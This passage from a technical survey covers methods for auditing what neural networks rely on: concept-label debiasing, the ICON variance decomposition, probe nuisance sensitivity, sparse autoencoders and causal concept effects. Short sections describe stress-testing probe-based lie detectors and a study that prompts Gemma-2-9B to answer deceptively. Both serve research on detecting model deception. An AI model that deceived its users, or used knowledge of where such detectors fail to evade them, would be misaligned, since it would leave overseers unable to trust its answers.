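Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, applied instrumental variables, a method from econometrics, to concept bottleneck models. These models predict named concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts. The data were 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled for 312 concepts such as "green back". For 112 of the concepts, a network could predict the label better from the photograph than from the species. This could be noise, or something such as a green reflection may have affected both the photograph and the annotator's judgement.

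They write the label as c = d + h(u), where d is the true concept and u is the hidden influence. An instrument is a variable that correlates with the concept but not with u, and they use the species for this. The procedure has three steps:

1. Replace each photograph's concept labels with the average labels for its species. If u is independent of species, its effect averages out.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photographs.
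3. Predict the species from the predicted concepts.

In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the colours and reflections led an annotator to mark the back as definitely green, a label of 1. The average label for the species was 0.12, and the new network predicted 0.11. The share of photographs with the right species among the top five predictions rose from 39.5% to 49.3%.

The method cannot remove a shortcut like the microscope rim, because the clinic influences both the rim and the diagnosis. Averaging over the melanoma photos would preserve the rim's association with melanoma. In a task with only two classes, averaging also leaves each concept with just two values, one per class, so all the concepts become perfectly correlated. The method is better suited to cleaning up unreliable labels when there are many classes.

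Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, instead adjust the concept directions in a finished network. In a collection of celebrity faces, beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, so their concept activation vectors (CAVs) point in similar directions. The researchers start with difference-of-means CAVs and minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

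where L_CAV measures how well the directions fit their own concepts, the rows of C are the directions and I is the identity matrix. The second term is zero only when all directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, and α sets its weight. The directions became nearly perpendicular, and their AUROC for detecting the concepts fell only slightly.

In the earlier example with 1,000 auditing photos, this can work well. The difference of means gives (1, 0.95) for the rim and (0.99, 1) for the timestamp, although the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the two estimates apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular brings each within one degree of its true direction. But the estimates start less than two degrees apart, so a small sampling error could swap them. The method also assumes that the network encodes the concepts at right angles, which a high AUROC can't confirm.

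### How ICON divides a layer

In August 2026, Rane and colleagues proposed measuring all the concepts together. Their method, Independent Canonical Concept (ICON) decomposition, divides a layer's variance among the concepts, the outcome and an unexplained remainder. It has five steps:

1. Put the concept labels and the outcome into one table, with a row for each image and a column for each variable. Rescale every column, and every activation in the layer, to mean 0 and variance 1.
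2. Use partial least squares (PLS) to find a weighted mix of the columns and a weighted mix of the activations with the largest possible covariance. The weights in each mix have squares that add up to 1.
3. Subtract from the table and the layer what their respective mixes explain, and repeat step 2 on the remainders. Stop when a new pair of mixes accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between table and layer.
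4. Within each pair, order the variables by their squared weights. Predict the activation mix from the variables in that order, crediting each with the variance it adds.
5. Add up each variable's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance. The shares and the unexplained remainder then add up to 1.

When the layer equals A, the covariances with A and B are 1 and 0.6, so PLS gives them weights of 0.86 and 0.51. The squared weights are 0.74 and 0.26, so A enters first and gets 100%, which is correct.

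Every result is a share of variance, so an auditor can compare layers of different sizes, and yes-or-no concepts with continuous ones. The auditor can also see from the unexplained share whether a list accounts for most of a layer's variance or little of it.

### The price of the ordering rule

Giving shared variance to the stronger concept prevents many false alarms but can exaggerate small differences. If the layer equals A + 0.9B, A gets 82% and B gets 18%, and these shares swap if the layer equals 0.9A + B. Two training runs of the same network could therefore produce very different audits. Rane and colleagues present the rule as a convention for screening, since no calculation can determine which concept the shared variance belongs to, and suggest using the PLS weights to see which concepts overlap.

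Labelling errors can also change the order. Suppose a layer encodes only the rim, and 190 of the 200 photos with a rim also have a timestamp, as before. The timestamp label alone explains 94% of the layer's variance. If the annotator misses 20 rims at random, the rim label explains only 88%, so the timestamp enters first and is credited with 94%. The rule then ranks the concept with more accurate labels first, even though the network does not use it.

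The outcome can also receive credit for variance it shares with a concept. This is useful when the concept only accompanies the outcome, but it can hide a real shortcut. Suppose a network's score equals a genuine sign of melanoma plus half the rim, with each scaled to variance 1. The genuine sign isn't on the auditor's list. It correlates with melanoma at 0.9, and with the rim only because both correlate with melanoma. If the rim also correlates with melanoma at 0.9 in the auditing photos, ICON gives 88% to the outcome and 2% to the rim. If the rim's correlation with melanoma is only 0.3, the outcome gets 73% and the rim gets 15%, although the network is the same. An auditor should therefore look for data in which the suspected shortcut does not correlate strongly with the outcome.

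### Ninety simulated networks

To test ICON against a known answer, Rane and colleagues used a simulator that draws small images of coloured shapes. They chose which of 100 concepts influenced the images, the outcome, or both. Thirteen concepts influenced only the images, two influenced both, and three influenced only the outcome. Sixty had no influence but correlated at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with a concept that affected the images, and the other 22 were unrelated to anything. A concept's true importance was the share of a layer's variance that came from varying it in the simulator, so the 85 concepts that didn't influence the images had a true importance of zero.

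They trained 90 networks, covering six strengths of confounding, five layer sizes and three random starts. They audited each with 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated shares. If the true shares were 70% and 30% and a method estimated 50% for each, the error would be 0.2. The table gives the median errors.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
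|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept alone) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON was clearly more accurate at the inner layers and about equal to partial R² at the output, where there is only one number to explain. Its advantage came mostly from handling correlations better. Probes gave concepts with no effect 8 to 12 times as much importance when concepts were correlated at 0.6 as when they were unrelated. With ICON, that importance rose by at most a fifth. ICON's error also levelled off at about 250 images, whereas partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it one layer before the output.

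An error of 0.34 still means that ICON assigned about a third of the importance to the wrong concepts. The simulation also suits ICON's ordering rule, because the concepts that affect the images are independent, so the A + B case, in which two correlated concepts both matter, never arises. Scores from probes and CAVs aren't shares of variance, so part of their error comes from converting them to a common scale.

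In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes recovered known concepts about equally well until the correlation between pairs in the training data exceeded 0.5. This seems more favourable to probes than the simulation, but the simulation measured how much importance they give to concepts with no effect. A probe can recover known concepts well and still give too much importance to ones with no effect.

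### Planted artifacts as controls

Rane and colleagues inserted microscope rims and timestamps into the ISIC 2019 skin photographs, after excluding the 795 photos with a natural microscope rim, which left 24,536. The insertions served as both positive controls, which test whether a method detects something known to be there, and negative controls, which test whether it avoids false detections when there is nothing to find. Their concept list contained the nine diagnoses and nine artifacts, including band-aids, rulers and skin markings.

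For the positive control, they trained ten networks, with rims on 0% of the melanoma photos for the first, 10% for the second, and so on up to 90%. They measured each network's dependence on the rim by comparing its accuracy on test photos with rims inserted at its training rate to its accuracy on photos without rims. The accuracy gap grew from 0.2 percentage points at the 10% rate to 7.0 at 90%. They then audited all ten networks on the same photos, with rims on 10% of the melanomas. The rim's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43% as the shortcut got stronger.

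In one negative control, the researchers took the network trained on photos without rims and audited it on photos in which the correlation between rims and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always gave the rim less than 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's figure rose with the correlation to as much as 12%. Another control tested for timestamps in a network that had learned the rim shortcut but was trained on photos without timestamps. ICON again stayed below 1% as the correlation between timestamps and rims in the auditing photos increased. Difference-of-means CAVs gave the timestamp about 9%, and ordinary CAVs gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the auditing dataset.

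These percentages exclude unexplained variance so that the methods can be compared. The 43% is therefore a share of the variance the list explained, not of all the variance in the output. The listed variables left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained at the inner layers. At the output, they left 55% unexplained in the network without the shortcut and 42% in the one trained with rims on 40% of melanomas.

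The controls are good evidence that ICON can distinguish a learned shortcut from an artifact that only occurs alongside it. But the conditions were favourable, because the labels for the inserted artifacts were perfect and the positive control used photos with a rim-melanoma correlation of only 0.30. The negative controls again depend on the assumption that unfamiliar artifacts have no effect on the network.

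### A binge-drinking model that detected sex

Rane and colleagues then audited two networks whose workings were unknown. Both used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older people. The list had 30 concepts covering demographics, health, income and scanner settings.

One network was trained to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge. A study of teenagers, *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (Rane, de Man and colleagues, 2022), had raised the possibility that older brains would show a similar signature. The network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance at the output to sex, more than to any other concept, and almost no additional variance to whether a person binged. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to drinking itself, body mass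 index and past addiction as well, so its results left open whether the network had found a sign of drinking.

To check, the researchers trained a new network on a sample in which sex no longer correlated with binge drinking. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two thirds of the original network's advantage over guessing had disappeared. A rough calculation supports the same reading. Sex and binge drinking correlated at about 0.23 in the original sample, so if both variables split the sample evenly, guessing from sex alone would be right (1 + 0.23) / 2 ≈ 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original network. A network with a different architecture reached 61.2%, and ICON attributed 46% of its output to sex.

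Retraining can show how much of the achievable accuracy depends on a correlation in the data. Because the retrained network is a different one, the result cannot prove that the original network used sex, but together with the 40% share, it makes any other explanation unlikely. The remaining 3.3 points could be a weak sign of drinking, although chance alone produces an error of about 1.4 points in a test on 1,200 people.

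### A brain-age model with no large shortcut

The other network estimated a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the gap between estimated and actual age reveals accelerated ageing caused by disease. The gap would not reliably show this if the estimate depended on the scanner or on the person's social circumstances. ICON attributed 77% of the variance at the output to age and under 1% to all other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained.

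After age, the probe scored highest on employment status. This score correctly reflects what the output encodes, because an estimate of someone's age helps predict whether they have retired. It does not mean that the network detects signs of retirement.

ICON's low scores for every concept except age need checking, because the outcome can account for the effect of a shortcut. Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight different concepts in all, and ran two checks on them.

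For the out-of-distribution test, they drew two groups of people with the same ages. In one group, they balanced the concept within each two-year age band so it no longer correlated with age, and in the other they kept the natural correlation. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the balanced group.

The conditional independence test checks whether the estimate still varies with a concept among people who are alike in age and in the other seven concepts. The table gives the results, with the largest P value from five versions of the network. To allow for eight tests, the researchers required a P value below 0.00625.

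| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error when balanced (years) | P value, conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.4% | 0.001 | not possible | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | < 0.001 |
| Alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
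| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | not possible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant, and all were tiny compared with 2.89 years. This is good evidence that the network's accuracy doesn't depend on using any of the six tested concepts as a stand-in for age. But the test was impossible for scan date and employment status, the concepts that ICON and the probe ranked first. For example, the youngest age band had no retired people to balance against the employed.

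The conditional independence test found small dependencies on three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age. This agreement is encouraging, but the methods differ less clearly than it suggests. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold, household income was only slightly further from it, and the probe had also ranked reaction time third.

### What a conditional independence test can establish

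This audit uses a test from *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018). The test predicts the network's output from age and the other concepts, and separately predicts the concept being tested from the same variables. It multiplies the two prediction errors for each person and checks whether the products average zero. The average is positive if people whose estimates are higher than predicted also tend to drink more often than predicted.

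Shah and Peters prove that no such test can work for every kind of data when the variables held constant are continuous. If a test always keeps its false alarm rate below a chosen level, its chance of detecting a real dependence is no higher than that level. Their own test therefore assumes that both sets of predictions are accurate enough. It can also miss a nonlinear dependence. For example, if scanner table positions above and below the average both raised the estimated age, positive and negative products could cancel out.

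A detected dependence is not necessarily a shortcut either. Heavy drinking might age the brain, in which case a sound network would give heavy drinkers higher estimates than others of their age. The test would detect this dependence, even though it is what researchers want the brain-age gap to reveal. Scan date has no such biological explanation, so the dependence on it is more suspicious, even if small.

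*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduces two tests for confounding bias. Spisak points out that a correlation between predictions and a suspected confounder proves little, because both may be correlated with the target. His partial confounder test checks whether predictions depend on the confounder once the target is known. It shuffles the confounder's values between people while preserving its relationship with the target, then compares how well the original and shuffled values explain the predictions. His full confounder test checks whether predictions still carry information about the target once the confounder is known. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applied both tests to UK Biobank data.

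The full test would suit the binge-drinking network, where the question is whether anything besides sex contributes to its accuracy. A significant result would mean that the network's output contains information about drinking beyond what sex provides, but a non-significant result could mean either that it doesn't or that the sample was too small.

### Missing concepts and other limits

ICON can score only the concepts on the list. If the layer equals A and the auditor lists only B, B gets 36% and 64% remains unexplained, which suggests that something is missing from the list. A stronger correlation leaves less unexplained. In the rim example, an auditor who listed the timestamp but not the rim would see 94% for the timestamp and 6% unexplained. A small unexplained share therefore doesn't prove that the list contains the right concepts.

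A large unexplained share is also ambiguous, because ICON measures only linear relationships. Suppose an activation equals the square of a person's horizontal position in the scanner, so it is high on the far left and far right. If people lie on both sides equally often, a linear model explains none of the activation's variance, so ICON counts all of it as unexplained even though position is on the list.

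The shares also depend on how common a concept is in the auditing data. If a rim adds 4 to a score that otherwise has a variance of 1, the rim accounts for 80% of the total variance when half the photos have one, but 14% when 1% do. A rare artifact can therefore have a small share and still determine the prediction for every photo that contains it.

Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through several layers, because the rim lasted to the output only in networks that had learned the shortcut. This method can still miss a cue that the network uses and then drops, such as the lighting cue.

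Like filters and patterns, ICON cannot separate two concepts that always occur together in the auditing data. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as an observational method and advise testing the concepts it identifies. Even a 43% share shows only that the output varies with the rim across the auditing photos. A feature missing from the list could cause the same correlation.

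## Checking what a language-model probe measures

Researchers also use probes to read concepts from language models, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Text is easier to edit than a photograph because an auditor can often rewrite one sentence and leave the rest alone. The auditor can then check whether anything besides the concept changes the probe's score.

AUROC alone can't show whether a probe's score responds only to its target. Let the target T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. N is a nuisance, an attribute other than the target that the score should not respond to. Suppose one probe's score equals T and another's equals T + 0.5N. The second probe gives at least 1 to every review with good service and at most 0.5 to every other review, so both probes rank the good-service reviews above all the others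 and have an AUROC of 1. But if someone changes only the food sentence from praise to criticism, the first score stays the same and the second falls by 0.5.

With noise, the contaminated score can even look better. In the table, both scores include normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and opinions of food and service are assumed to agree in 90% of reviews.

| Score | AUROC, all reviews | AUROC, only reviews where food and service disagree | Shift when only the food changes |
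|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.5 |

The food opinion usually matches the service opinion, so it helps the second probe on ordinary reviews and hurts it only on those where the two opinions conflict.

### Editing only the nuisance

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how strongly real probes depend on a nuisance in four settings:

- In restaurant reviews, the target is the opinion of the service and the nuisance is the opinion of the food.
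- In short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance is gender.
- In product reviews, the target is a negative opinion and the nuisance is the use of negation words such as "not".
- The last setting also uses product reviews, but the nuisance is whether the writers refer to themselves, with words such as "I" or "my".

Klein took activations from seven layers of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and fitted 70 probes per setting using differences of means, logistic regression and partial least squares. The target and the nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts.

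Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. Klein measured this gap on texts in which target and nuisance were unrelated. If good-service reviews average 3, bad-service reviews average 1, and flipping the opinion of the food raises the score by an average of 1.2, the sensitivity is 0.6.

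People had written the restaurant edits, and a language model made the others, for example by swapping a biography's pronouns and first name, or by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models then compared the texts in each pair, and Klein kept an edit only if both judged that the target had not changed. As a control, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms. These moved the scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06.

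The table gives nuisance sensitivity for probes trained with 90% agreement. The range covers all probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's. The last three columns give the sensitivity of the probe that each selection rule picks.

| Setting and model | Range among equally accurate probes | Highest AUROC | Highest AUROC on conflicting texts | Same rule, with nuisance-erased probes available |
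|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food, Qwen | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Service / food, Gemma | 0.25–0.63 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender, Qwen | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Occupation / gender, Gemma | 0.11–0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Opinion / negation, Qwen | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Opinion / negation, Gemma | 0.02–0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Opinion / first person, Qwen | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
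| Opinion / first person, Gemma | 0.06–0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Qwen probes for service quality in restaurant reviews had an AUROC of about 0.97, but rewriting only the food sentence moved their scores by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad and good service. On reviews where food and service differed in quality, the AUROC of Qwen's most accurate probes was between 0.44 and 0.69, so some did worse than guessing. AUROC would not have helped identify the less sensitive probes, because its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models.

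The exact size of the restaurant effect is less certain. The estimate uses only the 86 of 210 edits that both judges accepted. With all 210, the sensitivity of the near-best Qwen probes was 0.61 to 1.15 instead of 0.46 to 0.89. The filter hardly changed the ranking of the probes, so the finding that equally accurate probes differ in sensitivity does not depend on the judges.

### Two sources of sensitivity

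A probe can pick up confounders from its training data, because a difference of means includes whatever accompanies the target, as it did with the rim and the timestamp. Suppose good service and good food each add 1 to a separate activation. If 90% of good-service reviews praise the food but only 10% of bad-service reviews do, the difference of means is (1, 0.8), so editing the food in a review moves the score 0.8 times as much as editing the service. If half of each group praise the food, the difference is (1, 0) and editing the food doesn't change the score.

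The most accurate probes trained on decorrelated data came close to this ideal in three of Klein's settings, where their sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero. On restaurant reviews, their sensitivity still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 with Qwen.

The remaining effect arises because the food and service directions overlap. Suppose good food moves the activations by (0.7, 0.7), which lies partly along the service direction, (1, 0). The difference of means on balanced data is still (1, 0), so a food edit moves the score by 0.7. A logistic regression probe can avoid this with weights of (1, −1), which cancel the effect of food on the score. In the restaurant data, the food and service directions had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

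The two product-review settings show that a nuisance can affect a probe even if it isn't linked to the target outside the training sample. Negation words appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. But when Klein made each nuisance agree with the target in 90% of the training texts, the median sensitivity was 0.11 to 0.16 higher for first person and 0.09 to 0.11 higher for negation than with decorrelated training. An auditor therefore has to check the probe's training sample and cannot rely on general knowledge about which attributes go together.

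### A procedure for checking a probe

Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on conflicting texts lowered sensitivity in every setting where the default choice was clearly sensitive. It cost at most 0.012 of AUROC on average. Adding probes fitted after erasing the nuisance from the activations lowered it further, at an average cost of at most 0.007. (The next section covers erasure and its limits.) Klein's results suggest the following steps:

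1. List the target and every plausible nuisance, and label a set of texts for all of them.
2. Count how often each combination of target and nuisance occurs in the training data. If some are rare, collect more examples or resample until all are equally common.
3. Fit probes with several methods and at several layers, including some with the nuisance erased.
4. Choose the probe with the highest AUROC on conflicting texts, and check that its overall AUROC is still close to the best.
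5. On new texts, make edits that change only the nuisance, only the target, or only neutral wording. A good probe responds strongly to the target edits, and no more to the nuisance edits than to the placebo.
6. Look at the size of individual shifts as well as their average. After decorrelated training on restaurant reviews, food edits moved Qwen's scores by a median of 0.07 on average but 0.25 in absolute size, because shifts in opposite directions cancelled.

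A probe that responds well to target edits still needs to be tested with nuisance edits. Rewriting the service sentence shifted the score of every near-best restaurant probe by at least 84% of the class gap, including probes that also responded to the food. The conflicting texts can't replace the edits, because a score equal to −N would have a perfect AUROC on them without measuring the target.

### Nuisances that nobody listed

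The procedure works only for confounders that someone has thought of, and lie detectors show how easily people miss one. These detectors are probes that predict from a language model's activations whether its answer is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that existing detectors tracked other things that usually accompany true answers, such as following instructions. They built three test sets in which the suspected confounder accompanied false answers instead of true ones. In one, the instructions require an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it.

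Each of the eight published detectors failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three. Its training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, so its success on the instruction test is partly expected, but the result agrees with Klein's finding that decorrelated training data removes most of the problem.

One way to look for unlisted nuisances is to study a probe's mistakes. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used them to build deliberately misaligned concept activation vectors (CAVs) for an image classifier, ResNet50. For the concept "horse", the procedure was:

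1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on other photographs without a horse, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary photographs without a horse.
4. Test both probes on new photographs with and without horses.

The second probe was trained without any examples of horses, so it can only learn features that accompany or resemble horses, such as pasture. Across 148 concepts, these misaligned probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two different concepts that share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

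This is strong evidence that accuracy doesn't show what a CAV represents. It is weaker evidence about how much of an ordinary CAV is spurious, because a false positive such as a donkey may share real parts with the concept, like a mane and hooves.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random ones. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for difference-of-means CAVs, but only from 63% to 59% for probes trained to match the object's outline. Some of the drop may occur because pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which could disturb how the network encodes the object. Even so, an auditor can use the false positives to identify which nuisances to label and test.

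### Sparse autoencoders and correlated concepts

Another approach is to find features first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features, without concept labels, by training to reconstruct a layer's activations from them. A penalty keeps only a few features active for any one input. Researchers then interpret each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tests whether such features represent known concepts separately. The researchers generated 382,459 sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They raised the correlation between two of the labels, positive sentiment and science, in steps from 0 to 1. For each concept, they found the feature that best matched its label and measured how strongly that feature correlated with the label on test sentences where the concepts were uncorrelated.

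Supervised probes matched the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did until the training correlation reached 0.9. Performance held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 for both the probes and SpADE, a type of sparse autoencoder. It held steady up to 1 for sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences. However, sparse shift autoencoders used the final layer, while the other methods used a middle one.

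A steady result on this measure does not rule out contamination. If T and N are unrelated and equally variable, the score T + 0.5N still correlates at 0.89 with T. Klein's 70% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4. At that level, the near-best Qwen probes for restaurant service already had a sensitivity to food of 0.15 to 0.54.

The researchers then steered the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, by setting one feature to five times its highest normal value. They used probes at the final layer to measure how each concept changed. Most features responded to only one concept in the input, but steering them often changed several.

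The researchers measured this by dividing the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder and the model. With about eight other values, 0.25 means that a typical side effect was roughly half as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 means about 15% as large. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects were predictable, but each feature still affected more than one concept.

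### From the score to the model's answer

Klein's edits test the probe, not what the language model writes. If the "service" score changes with the food, the probe is mixing the two, but the model may still keep them separate. Other researchers have therefore changed a model's activations and looked at its answers.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that detects true statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer's activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, then by how much a small change in each affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers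 flipped between "true" and "false".

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Strongest response in the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its activation multiplied by its alignment with the probe. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 2 contributes 0.6. Selecting features by contribution produced nearly three times as many flips as selecting them by alignment alone.

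Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model's answers did depend on what this probe read. The result is therefore a reason not to judge features by the probe's weights, rather than an example of a concept the model encodes but ignores. The flips also did not make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "true" to "false". The study covers one layer of one model on one task.

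Other work did find concepts that a probe could read but that gave little control. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six sizes of the Pythia language model at eight points in training. Probes read the target almost perfectly from the earliest point, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 cases, made it worse in four and improved it in one. But a different direction might have worked better, because Xun steered with the probe's weights, which form a filter for detecting the concept and need not point along the direction in which the layer encodes it.

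The gap between prediction and control also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether directions for relations between broader and narrower concepts can both predict and change a model's words. The directions did both fairly well in two Llama models, but in Qwen3 14B they often predicted words reasonably accurately and changed them only weakly.

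A task with a known solution allows a more exact test. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small language models on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. A probe could estimate the depth, the number of open brackets. On harder versions of the task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the depth direction did not lower accuracy. Blocking the second layer's access to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when access to a random position was blocked.

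The models may still make some use of depth. Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the step that determines which earlier bracket the second layer reads, and found that the depth and distance directions contributed to that step.

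## Testing reliance by changing the feature

Probes, concept directions and variance shares describe how activations vary across a set of inputs. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, an auditor has to change only that feature and see whether the output changes. The auditor can change the feature in the photograph or text, copy activations from another input, or erase a layer's information about the concept. Changing the input gives the clearest answer but requires an edit that alters nothing else. Changing the activations avoids this edit but can put a layer into a state that no real input produces.

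### Changing the input

Suppose a classifier scores photographs for how likely they are to show a waterbird. It outputs 0.8 if the background is water and 0.2 if it is land, whatever the bird. In the auditing photos, 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds are on water. The average score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for waterbirds and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 for landbirds. This difference of 0.48 could be mistaken for an effect of the bird. Swapping the bird while keeping the background doesn't change any score, so the bird's causal effect is 0. Swapping the background instead changes every score by 0.6.

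Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the quantity that these swaps measure. For a classifier f, an image I and a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0), it is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where E is the average over images. The do-operator means that someone sets the concept to a value, regardless of what it normally occurs with. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to have the concept with images that don't, which gives 0.48 for the bird. The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, so it fails for concepts that exclude each other.

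The researchers built images whose contents they controlled, so that they would have true effects for comparison. In one dataset, networks had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour. In another, they had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the picture. The table gives results for networks trained with different shares of the concept in the two classes.

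| Task and share with the concept in each class | True CaCE | CaCE from generated pairs | CaCE from a real image and a generated one | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
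| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The difference without intervention overstated the effect in every row. In another test, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network still learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score was 1.

Only someone who controls how the images are made can measure the true effect. For other images, Goyal and colleagues trained a generator that takes the class, the concept and a random code as separate inputs. Generating both images of a pair from the same code gave estimates close to the true effect. Generating only the altered version of a real image was less accurate, giving an estimate of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. The code inferred from the real image may still have contained its colour.

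They also propose two checks on a generator. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing an irrelevant dummy concept should have none. On pictures of coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and changing the dummy concept had an effect of 0.003.

An edit gives a false positive if it also changes something else that the network uses. For example, a generator trained on street photographs may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Labelling the edited images for other concepts can reveal this. The edit may also leave visible traces, such as a smudge where a ruler was removed from a photograph of skin. An auditor can test whether such traces affect the score by repainting a patch of plain skin of the same size.

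False negatives occur when the network has a second cue for the same output. Suppose it outputs 1 if a photo has a rim, a ruler or both. In a photo with both, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter, but removing both lowers it to 0. Auditors can find such cases by editing suspected features together as well as separately. An average such as CaCE can also miss reliance when shifts in opposite directions cancel, as some did in Klein's tests.

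### Edited restaurant reviews

For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing only one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise), which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for all four aspects, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended change. Klein's tests of service probes used edits from this collection.

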